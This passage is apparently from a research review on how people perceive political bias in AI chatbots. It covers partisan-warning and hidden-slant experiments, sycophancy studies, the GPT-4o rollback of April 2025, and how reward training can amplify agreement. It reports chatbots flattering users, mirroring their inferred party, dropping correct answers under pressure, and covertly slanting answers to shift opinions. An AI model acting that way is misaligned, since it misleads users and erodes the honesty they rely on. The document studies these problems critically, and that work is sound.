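Human raters also disagree with each other. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), which studied social rather than partisan bias, found that people were inconsistent in scoring individual answers. The AI judge followed the overall trend in their ratings but did not reliably match their scores for individual answers. Some of the apparent error in an AI judge may therefore be noise in the human ratings.

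These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Trained assistants try to apply one standard and set their own politics aside, and averaging their scores removes much of the bias that remains. Ordinary partisans do not share a standard, so a model may be good at estimating the part of a slant rating that most readers share but bad at predicting how far Republicans and Democrats will differ, or whether a particular edit will change anyone's mind.

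An AI judge's ratings can also correlate highly with people's ratings and still be consistently off. If the judge rated every answer 0.2 points further right than people did, the correlation could still be perfect, but the judge would rate some left-leaning answers as neutral. Sakhawat and colleagues found errors in the other direction, with models often classifying neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A developer who wants to replace human raters with a model would need to check its average scores as well as its rankings, separately for Democrats and Republicans.

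## Experiments that separate perceived bias from actual slant

A chatbot can start to seem more biased because its answers have changed or because its reputation has. Westwood and colleagues removed most of the effect of reputation from their ratings by hiding the models' names, but ordinary users know which chatbot they are using and may have heard politicians or campaigners accuse it of bias. Other researchers have separated the two causes by changing one at a time. They told people in one experiment that ChatGPT was biased against their party, without changing ChatGPT itself, and in another they gave a model a political slant without telling participants.

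### Warning people about an unchanged chatbot

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of such accusations on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They discussed it with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers gave the model the same instructions for every participant, which were to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

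Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- *No message:* participants saw only a waiting screen.
- *General caution:* participants read that companies try to make AI systems balanced but that no system is perfectly neutral.
- *Partisan warning:* Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material and might be biased against conservative positions. Democrats read the reverse.
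- *Stronger partisan warning:* participants also read about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats learned of his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump.

Afterwards, participants said whether they thought ChatGPT had a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or neither. Without a message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their own party. Both partisan warnings made this answer more common in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The warnings almost certainly increased disagreement about which way ChatGPT leaned, since more Republicans now said left and more Democrats said right.

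The warnings also made ChatGPT less persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a message, 0.93 after the partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The partisan warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% CI 9–35%) and the stronger one by 28% (95% CI 16–40%). Without a message, 34.4% of participants gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. The general caution made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the claim that ChatGPT was on the other side, not to a reminder that AI is imperfect.

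There was little sign that participants simply tuned out ChatGPT because they distrusted it, which would have made their replies shorter or more dismissive. After the stronger warning, they wrote more and argued more, according to an AI model that compared the transcripts in pairs. This fits Edwards and Smith's finding that people work harder to refute arguments that conflict with their beliefs. Since a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, the conversations also differed. Some participants may have judged ChatGPT more harshly because they had just had a more heated argument with it.

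The answers about bias are weaker evidence than the change in persuasion. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT leans left may repeat the claim when asked. The question was also about ChatGPT in general, so the answers reflect its reputation more than the text on the screen.

Democrats were warned that ChatGPT leaned right. The warning used only true statements and real photographs, but it was probably misleading, because OpenAI's models lean left by American standards. If people had checked the warnings against what ChatGPT wrote, this one should have worked less well than the one Republicans saw. Instead, the stronger warning had a slightly larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Some Democrats may have taken ChatGPT's case against rent control as confirmation that it was right-wing, but the warnings worked whether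 or not the mistaken belief was one that the participant's party tends to favour. They also worked about as well on weak partisans as on strong ones.

### Slanting the model without a warning

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) varied the chatbot's actual slant without telling participants in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each person one of three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions told the model to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen. The instructions also banned words such as "liberal" and "Republican", because an obvious slant would have given the experiment away. Participants knew only that they would be talking to an AI model.

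In the first task, participants reported their opinions on two obscure topics before and after using the chatbot to learn about them. One was a topic that usually appeals to conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which has stricter rules on divorce. The other was a topic that usually appeals to liberals, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking.

Compared with the neutral model, the liberal model lowered support for the conservative topics among both Democrats and Republicans. The conservative model lowered support for the liberal topics in both parties and raised Democrats' support for the conservative ones. It did not detectably raise Republicans' support for the conservative topics, perhaps because Republicans already agreed with them. The liberal model raised support for the liberal topics no more than the neutral model did, and the neutral model made both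 parties more favourable to them.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The table shows how the budgets changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot was on the opposite political side from the participant.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
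|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

From before the conversation to after it, each group moved about 8% of the budget towards the other party's usual priorities. The difference from the neutral model was clearest for education and veterans among Democrats, and for public safety and education among Republicans.

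At the end, the researchers asked participants whether the models had been biased in any way. Among people who had used a slanted model, 54% said this was likely or definite, and the figure was the same in both parties. About 15% of those who had used the neutral model said so (17 of 111, inferred from the published totals).

The difference between 54% and 15% is good evidence against the independence claim, that perceived bias has nothing to do with slant. Nobody had seen a label or a warning, so the additional suspicion must have come from the answers. But many people missed the slant, and even the 54% probably overstates how many detected it. If 15% of people would call any model biased, the share d who really noticed can be worked out from

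d + 0.15 × (1 − d) = 0.54

which gives a d of about 0.46. More than half of the participants, on this estimate, did not notice that they were talking to a model with instructions to be politically radical.

Few people know the arguments about the Lacey Act. Participants would probably notice more bias on familiar subjects, as the better-informed students did in the Beirut experiment. The 54% also combines people whose model was slanted toward their own side with people whose model was slanted toward the other, so it doesn't show which kind of slant was easier to see.

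Participants who noticed the slant were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also could not randomly assign people to notice the slant, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* found a similar lack of awareness in a larger study of a different tool. Its 2,582 participants wrote about social issues, some of them with an AI system that suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. The opinions of those who used the system moved towards its position, and most of them did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

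### Fact-checkers with a visible political lean

Both experiments hid or held constant either the chatbot's reputation or its answers, which users might normally see change together. If a company openly builds a conservative chatbot, both will lean right. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, studied this situation with two fact-checking chatbots and 705 Americans.

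One chatbot searched left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also instructed each one to express the matching ideology. They didn't tell participants outright that the chatbots were liberal or conservative, but they named some of the outlets in advance and marked citations in blue or red. Most participants recognised the lean.

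Participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots. Trust in true headlines rose by an average of 0.93 points when the chatbot called them true, and trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 when it called them false. Trust also fell, by 0.96, when a chatbot mistakenly called a true headline false.

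The chatbot's perceived politics mattered much less than its verdict, and made a clear difference only for true headlines that favoured the other side. For example, a Republican's trust in a true headline that helped Democrats rose less if the chatbot seemed far to the left than if it seemed moderate. In the second experiment, participants chose their chatbot, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Few people therefore used a chatbot they saw as an opponent, and the effect of perceived politics did not reappear.

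These results seem to conflict with the 28% loss of persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but the two situations differ. A Republican can think that a chatbot is liberal and still trust it to check whether an event happened, especially when it cites sources, but arguing someone out of a belief about tax cuts is harder. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also said that bias might distort the answers, whereas He and colleagues only let people see where the information came from. Their experiment also had no group that used a fact-checker without a visible lean, so it cannot show how much trust both chatbots may have lost because their lean was visible.

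### Distinguishing a new reputation from new answers

Perceived bias can therefore rise when a model has not changed, and a model can have a strong slant that many users fail to notice. This means a developer can't rely on the number of complaints alone to judge whether an update went wrong or whether the answers are balanced.

The toy model from the first section suggests one way to tell the causes apart. In that model, b (0.5) is how strongly ratings respond to slant, h (1) is how far loyalty shifts them, and a negative rating means that an answer favours Democrats. Suppose Republicans start to rate ChatGPT half a point further left.

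| What has changed | Republicans' average rating | Democrats' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the answers are balanced | −1 | +1 |
| Republicans hear an accusation, which raises their h to 1.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| An update moves the slant of the answers to −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Republicans' ratings are the same in the last two rows, but Democrats' ratings change only when the answers change. In practice, Democrats also hear the accusation, and some may come to expect a left-wing slant. A developer could check for this by asking new raters to judge answers from before the update, labeled with the chatbot's name. If those answers also get worse ratings than they used to, the chatbot's reputation has probably changed.

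### When a warning is true

It can be rational to be less persuaded after a warning, because the warning can be accurate. The warning Republicans read was consistent with most of the evidence on OpenAI's models, and a person who learns that a source leans the other way has a reason to examine its arguments more closely.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about AI persuasion in a setting where the warning was true. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning cut the average change of opinion by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale, without significantly lowering trust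 in generative AI as a whole. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

This warning worked even though it named no party, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's general caution had no effect. The wording may explain the difference, since their caution reassured people that companies try to reduce bias, while Orchinik and Rand told people that the chatbot might have a motive. In the autocomplete study, researchers tried warning people both before and after, but "nothing helped", one of them, Naaman, told Scientific American. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that openly argues with them than a suggestion that becomes part of their own sentence.

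A similar drop in a chatbot's persuasiveness can help or harm the user. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the warning helped people keep their own opinions on contested issues when a chatbot was trying to manipulate them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's, it left more people with beliefs that most economists consider wrong. Neither result shows whether participants judged the chatbot's bias correctly, since people can resist a fair argument or accept a slanted one.

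### One conversation and months of use

All of these experiments measured reactions during or soon after a short session, and such effects can fade. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues' *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them made people feel warmer towards that party. In a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

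Real users may hear the same accusation every week, which could sustain its effect. But they also use the chatbot for recipes, homework and work emails, and many useful answers might outweigh a politician's complaint. Repeated use could make a hidden slant easier to notice, or so familiar that it seems normal. The experiments don't show which of these happens.

Chat logs cover longer periods, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they are more realistic than controlled experiments but are not designed to establish causes. Over six months, the model, the news and the user's opinions may all change. A company could get better evidence by showing a random half of its users an accurate notice about political slant, keeping the model unchanged, and asking both halves to rate the same set of answers every month.

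## Chatbots that agree with the user and are called unbiased

Fisher and colleagues built chatbots that leaned the same way for everyone, whereas a chatbot that agrees with each user leans a different way for different people. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear or to agree with their views, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

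### Three experiments on political agreement

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats, and the other three groups talked about gun control. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the participant's view in one of these three groups and to question it in another, and gave it no instructions in the third. Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

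The second experiment (1,019 people) switched to GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third (1,183 people) used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and tested both agreeing and disagreeing chatbots in versions that did and did not offer facts.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeing one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they came from a single brief conversation. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers, so the results for a chatbot instructed to agree may not apply to the one people use at home.

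In the third experiment, the agreeing chatbot made attitudes more extreme than the disagreeing one only when both offered facts. Agreement without facts mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Most of the effect on people's opinions therefore came from selective evidence, yet participants still did not see the agreeing chatbots as biased.

If a supporter of gun control gets the agreeing chatbot and an opponent gets the disagreeing one, both hear a case for gun control, but the supporter calls the chatbot unbiased and the opponent calls it highly biased. Ratings that follow slant could still produce this large perception gap. With the toy model's values from the first section (b = 0.5 for slant and h = 1 for loyalty), Democrats give a rating of zero to an answer that leans two points their way. Loyalty has moved the point that looks neutral to them, but their ratings still respond to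 the text, so they would notice if the answer leaned further.

The two chatbots also differed in manner. One kept contradicting the participant, and some people may have called it biased because it was argumentative. Readers can recognise a slant in their own favour in other settings. In Westwood and colleagues' study, Democrats saw most of the answers they rated as pro-Democratic. But they were judging answers to somebody else's question, whereas Rathje and colleagues' participants had just explained their views to the chatbot and been told they were right.

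### How often people described flattery as objective

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied personal quarrels instead of politics. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. In another, 804 people imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single reply. In both, participants rated the agreeing model's responses about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

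Participants also wrote a few sentences about their impressions. The researchers used a language model to identify reflections that described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased. These made up 7% of reflections on the agreeing model and 8% of those on the disapproving one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Popular accounts have made too much of this. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) states that participants "couldn't tell the difference" between the two kinds of response. But more than nine in ten reflections didn't mention objectivity, and people who didn't mention it may still have had an opinion about it. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory. It does show that some people described a model as fair without being asked, even when it flattered them.

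People can also notice a difference between chatbots without understanding its cause. In a technical task described in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), users rated a more sycophantic chatbot about as helpful and reliable as a less sycophantic one. In interviews, many said they had noticed the chatbots responding differently, but they put it down to how they had worded their prompts.

When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, they added an experiment in which they asked 801 people how objective the adviser seemed. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, making them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. The researchers did not assign anyone to see the adviser as objective, so the people who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

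Disagreeing chatbots seemed highly biased to participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments but not in these, probably in part because the studies measured bias differently. Everyone who is asked directly about bias gives a judgment, but people writing an open-ended reflection mention bias only if they think of it. The subject may also matter. A chatbot that argues against gun control sounds like one of two familiar political camps, but one that sides with a roommate in a quarrel doesn't, so the user has less reason to suspect bias.

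### The most accurate persona was the least liked

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. They instructed a "soft" version to be supportive and disagree only very gently, and a "hard" version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. A baseline version had no such instructions.

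First they tested each version by having it answer factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong or alternative answer. Then 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of the versions and rated the AI on five-point scales. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
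|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test in which nobody pushed back on their answers, so the differences in the table come from giving in to pushback rather than a lack of knowledge.

The objective version's ratings differed from the rest, but the other three versions were rated about the same. A model that kept most of its correct answers was respected about as much as one that abandoned nearly all of them. Extra flattery did not win the developers more approval, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable. On three sets of opinion questions, the baseline took the user's side 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

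The experiment's instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as how much they agreed with the user, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the two. People may have disliked being contradicted, or only the way the objective version contradicted them. The accuracy and approval scores also come from different tasks, so no participant saw one version get a fact right and then chose another that got it wrong. Participants were asked about respect, trust and satisfaction, not political bias.

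People may have disliked losing confidence in their opinion, which happened in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline. They changed their opinion about equally often with all four versions. Losing some confidence is a reasonable response to a good counterargument, but it isn't pleasant and would lower the chatbot's satisfaction score.

### Stating a party changes the answers

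Researchers instructed the agreeing chatbots in these experiments to agree, but ordinary models also adjust to the user without such instructions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, sometimes beginning with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or a matching sentence from a progressive Democrat.

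To score an answer, they compared it with the answers that Democrats and Republicans had given to the same question, using the *Wasserstein distance*. This measures how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. For a question with k ordered options, it can be written as

distance = (sum of the gaps between the two cumulative shares at each option) ÷ (k − 1)

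Suppose four options run from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose" and a model picks "favour". If Democrats split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the gaps are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, which average to a distance of 0.25. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the gaps are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.40, which average to 0.40, so the model's answer is closer to the Democrats' answers.

On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. The progressive sentence raised this to between 85% and 93%, and the conservative one lowered it to between 14% and 43%. The average change in distance was 8.0 times as large with the conservative sentence as with the progressive one.

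The models already gave mostly Democratic answers, so they had little room to move toward a progressive user, and that ratio does not show that their tendency to agree with conservatives was eight times as strong. The ratio also depends on the measure. In shares of questions, the conservative sentence moved the models by 28 to 62 percentage points and the progressive one by 10 to 17, a large difference but well short of eightfold.

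Törnberg and Schimmel go further and argue that standard questionnaires partly measure sycophancy towards the apparent asker. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models named the one Democrats prefer, even with no party mentioned. Asked to describe the asker, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. But describing the asker as a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers only slightly to the right, by about 0.03 on a set of 30 questions where the conservative sentence moved them by 0.47. Such a small shift is hard to explain if the models lean left because they adapt their answers to please academics.

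The conservative sentence may also have worked partly as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this fully explains the shift, because the models that started furthest left moved the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80 across the six models). But this pattern is weak evidence against that explanation. If every model had answered like a typical Republican, they would all have finished in roughly the same place, so those that started further left would have moved further.

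*AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok adjusted to a user's ideology even when the user only implied it. The study had AI-run personas talk to the chatbots over several turns about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. A Brazilian study, *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, found large differences between models. One small Llama model agreed with more than 90% of statements whatever the user's profile. A small Gemma model agreed less often, but its answers depended more on how the user was described, so opposing partisans would get different answers from it.

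### What memory changed in 160 accounts

The Princeton audit of ChatGPT users' own accounts shows how much of this people encounter in ordinary use. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so any two answers may differ somewhat by chance. To isolate the effect of memory, the Algorithms+Elections Project took the average difference in slant between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the average difference between two answers without memory. If those differences were 0.6 and 0.5 points, for example, memory would account for 0.1 points.

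The result, counting changes in either direction, was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The average movement towards the user's own side was 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was largest for questions about the news. The researchers found no substantial change in tone or in the sources ChatGPT cited.

Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. The AI judges scored the answer 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3, the most pro-Democratic score. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer that scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. Moving towards this user's side made the answer more balanced, because the answer with memory off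 leaned Democratic.

The average shift is far smaller than Törnberg and Schimmel's results might suggest, although the two studies used different models and measures. Törnberg and Schimmel's models had to choose one option immediately after reading the user's party. ChatGPT wrote full answers and could draw only on what it had stored from earlier conversations, much of which probably had nothing to do with politics. People who often discuss politics with a chatbot may get a larger shift. According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to mirror that person's views in long conversations.

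### Why ratings of different answers are hard to compare

In the Beirut experiment and its successors, both sides saw the same material, so any difference in their ratings had to come from the viewers. That conclusion doesn't hold when each user rates their own chatbot's answers, because those answers may differ.

The toy model can include this with one more term. Let m be the distance that personalisation moves each user's answers towards their own side. If an answer would otherwise have slant S, Democrats see S − m and Republicans see S + m, which gives

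- Democrats' average rating = b(S − m) + h
- Republicans' average rating = b(S + m) − h

The perception gap changes from 2h to 2h − 2bm. The table uses the same invented values as before and assumes an answer that would be balanced without personalisation.

| Shift towards the user (m) | Slant that Democrats and Republicans see | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | +1 | −1 |
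| 0.08, about the Princeton average | −0.08 and +0.08 | +0.96 | −0.96 |
| 2 | −2 and +2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both parties report no bias while reading answers that are four points apart. A company that surveyed these users would conclude that its chatbot had become fair. Personalisation as small as the Princeton researchers found barely affects the ratings, so for now most of the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' judgments of ChatGPT probably comes from the users themselves. Developers can't assume this will remain true as chatbots store more about people.

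To have both parties judge the same answers again, a developer could collect answers the chatbot gave to real users, remove anything personal and ask new raters from both parties to judge each one. If Democrats call the answers they received fair, but other Democrats and Republicans agree that those answers lean Democratic, the users' satisfaction is not good evidence of balance.

### Whether people want balance or agreement

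Westwood and colleagues found that people in both parties rated unslanted answers as higher quality. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them and called those chatbots unbiased. People may want balanced answers and be able to recognise them, or they may want agreement and call the answers they agree with "unslanted".

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Rathje and colleagues mainly compared agreement with disagreement. Someone who prefers a chatbot that agrees to one that disagrees might still like an even-handed one best. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) tested all three. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for the one that opposed it. Participants clearly trusted the opposing chatbot least. With only about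 80 participants, the difference between the other two could be chance, but there is no sign that people trusted the reinforcing chatbot more than the balanced one.

A better test would fix the slant of the answers in advance, so that it didn't depend on the rater's opinion. Researchers could write answers to one question at five levels of slant, from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, and have a separate panel from both parties confirm the order. They would record each participant's view, assign an answer at random, and ask how biased it was, how good it was and how closely it matched the participant's own opinion. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which participants were asked this last question about pairs of political explanations. Members of both parties should rate the middle answer highest for quality if they want balance and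 recognise it, but an answer on their own side highest if they want agreement.

Even then, Democrats might prefer an answer that leans their way because they sincerely believe it is fair. To test this, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants, truthfully, that the panel had judged the answer to favor their side. This should lower the ratings from people who value fairness but not from people who value agreement. Some people would lower their ratings only because they thought they should, so it would help to let all participants choose which chatbot to keep using for a few weeks.

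The middle answer needs particular care. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one because affirming and challenging people may each have effects of their own. But Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval. People can misread disagreement too. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 27% of participants were wrong about whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, and in one of the four conditions 46% were wrong. Researchers would also have to write each answer in both a warm and a blunt style. Otherwise they could repeat Naveed and Fain's problem and mistake a dislike of bluntness for a dislike of balance.

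## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what user ratings teach a model

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. The flattery was general, and OpenAI did not mention politics in either of its two accounts of the episode. Any lesson about partisan ratings is therefore an inference. If people call a chatbot unbiased when it agrees with them, training on their approval could teach a model to agree with their politics too. That would depend on how developers turn ratings into training scores and on which answers partisans approve of.

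### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The second explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

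The thumbs ratings are therefore only one possible cause of the flattery. Neither account reports a test that removed them and kept everything else the same, so we don't know how much they contributed. It also isn't clear how new they were. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed the company had never added such a reward before, and called using thumbs-up data at all "risky". But in its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models. The change may have been to make the ratings a separate signal, or to give that signal more weight.

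Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy, since a model trained to win approval should do well in a test of approval whether it has become more helpful or more flattering.

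OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when users' ratings were good, and to let users opt into an early trial and give direct feedback. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation, because one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

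Later models still flatter people. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark that the user really liked the piece. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive with the remark in 95% of comparisons.

### From ratings to a reward score

A reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score, r. Engineers usually assume that the scores are related to the choices by the *Bradley-Terry* formula:

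P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores imply that raters would split evenly. If 60% of raters choose answer a, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.41. If 90% choose it, the difference is about 2.2. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the expected split.

Each thumbs rating applies to a single response, not a pair. A developer can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use that prediction as the score, though OpenAI didn't explain in its accounts how it converted its own data.

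When engineers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, they normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known mathematical solution to this problem, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

original probability × exp(β × r)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model was equally likely to give two answers and 60% of raters prefer the first. With β at 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time. With β at 5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 10, 98%. A modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the answers.

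Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common when high-scoring answers show it disproportionately often. With gentle training, whether a model comes to agree with users more depends on whether answers that agree with them score higher on average than answers that correct them. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. The change is largest when the model is about as likely to agree as to correct the user. Their experiments concern users with false beliefs, whereas many political disagreements are about values, but the proof covers any trait.

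### Why one score averages over people who disagree

A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons from a mixed group ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to each alternative. They illustrate the danger with an invented chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less to everyone.

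Suppose users rate a chatbot's political answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Supporters of party A approve of 60% of even-handed answers, 75% of answers that favour A and 20% of answers that favour B. Supporters of party B also approve of 60% of even-handed answers, but the other two percentages are swapped. Nothing in the conversation reveals the user's party.

| Answer | Approval in party A | Approval in party B | Overall, equal numbers | Overall, A supplies 80% of ratings |
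|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Favours A | 75% | 20% | 47.5% | 64% |
| Favours B | 20% | 75% | 47.5% | 31% |

When both parties supply equal numbers of ratings, even-handed answers get 60% approval and partisan answers get 47.5%, although each party prefers answers that favor its own side. If A supplies a share s of the ratings, pro-A answers get 20% + 55% × s approval, which exceeds 60% when s is above about 73%. A chatbot's users would have to be very lopsided for this to happen, but the people who choose to rate political answers might be.

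The threshold can be lower when raters choose between answers, because a choice doesn't show how strongly they feel. Suppose everyone ranks their own side's answer first, the even-handed one second and the other side's last. If the two parties have equal numbers of raters, all three answers tie, and if party A has even a bare majority, pro-A answers win. If a fifth of each party instead ranks the even-handed answer first and its own side's second, party A needs two thirds of the raters for pro-A answers to win.

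Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences when their ratings shape the model. In the thumbs example, A's supporters could approve of only 20% of even-handed answers and no pro-B ones. If the two sides had equal numbers of raters, the pro-A answer would then win with 47.5% approval, against 40% for the even-handed answer and 37.5% for the pro-B one.

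### When the conversation reveals the user's party

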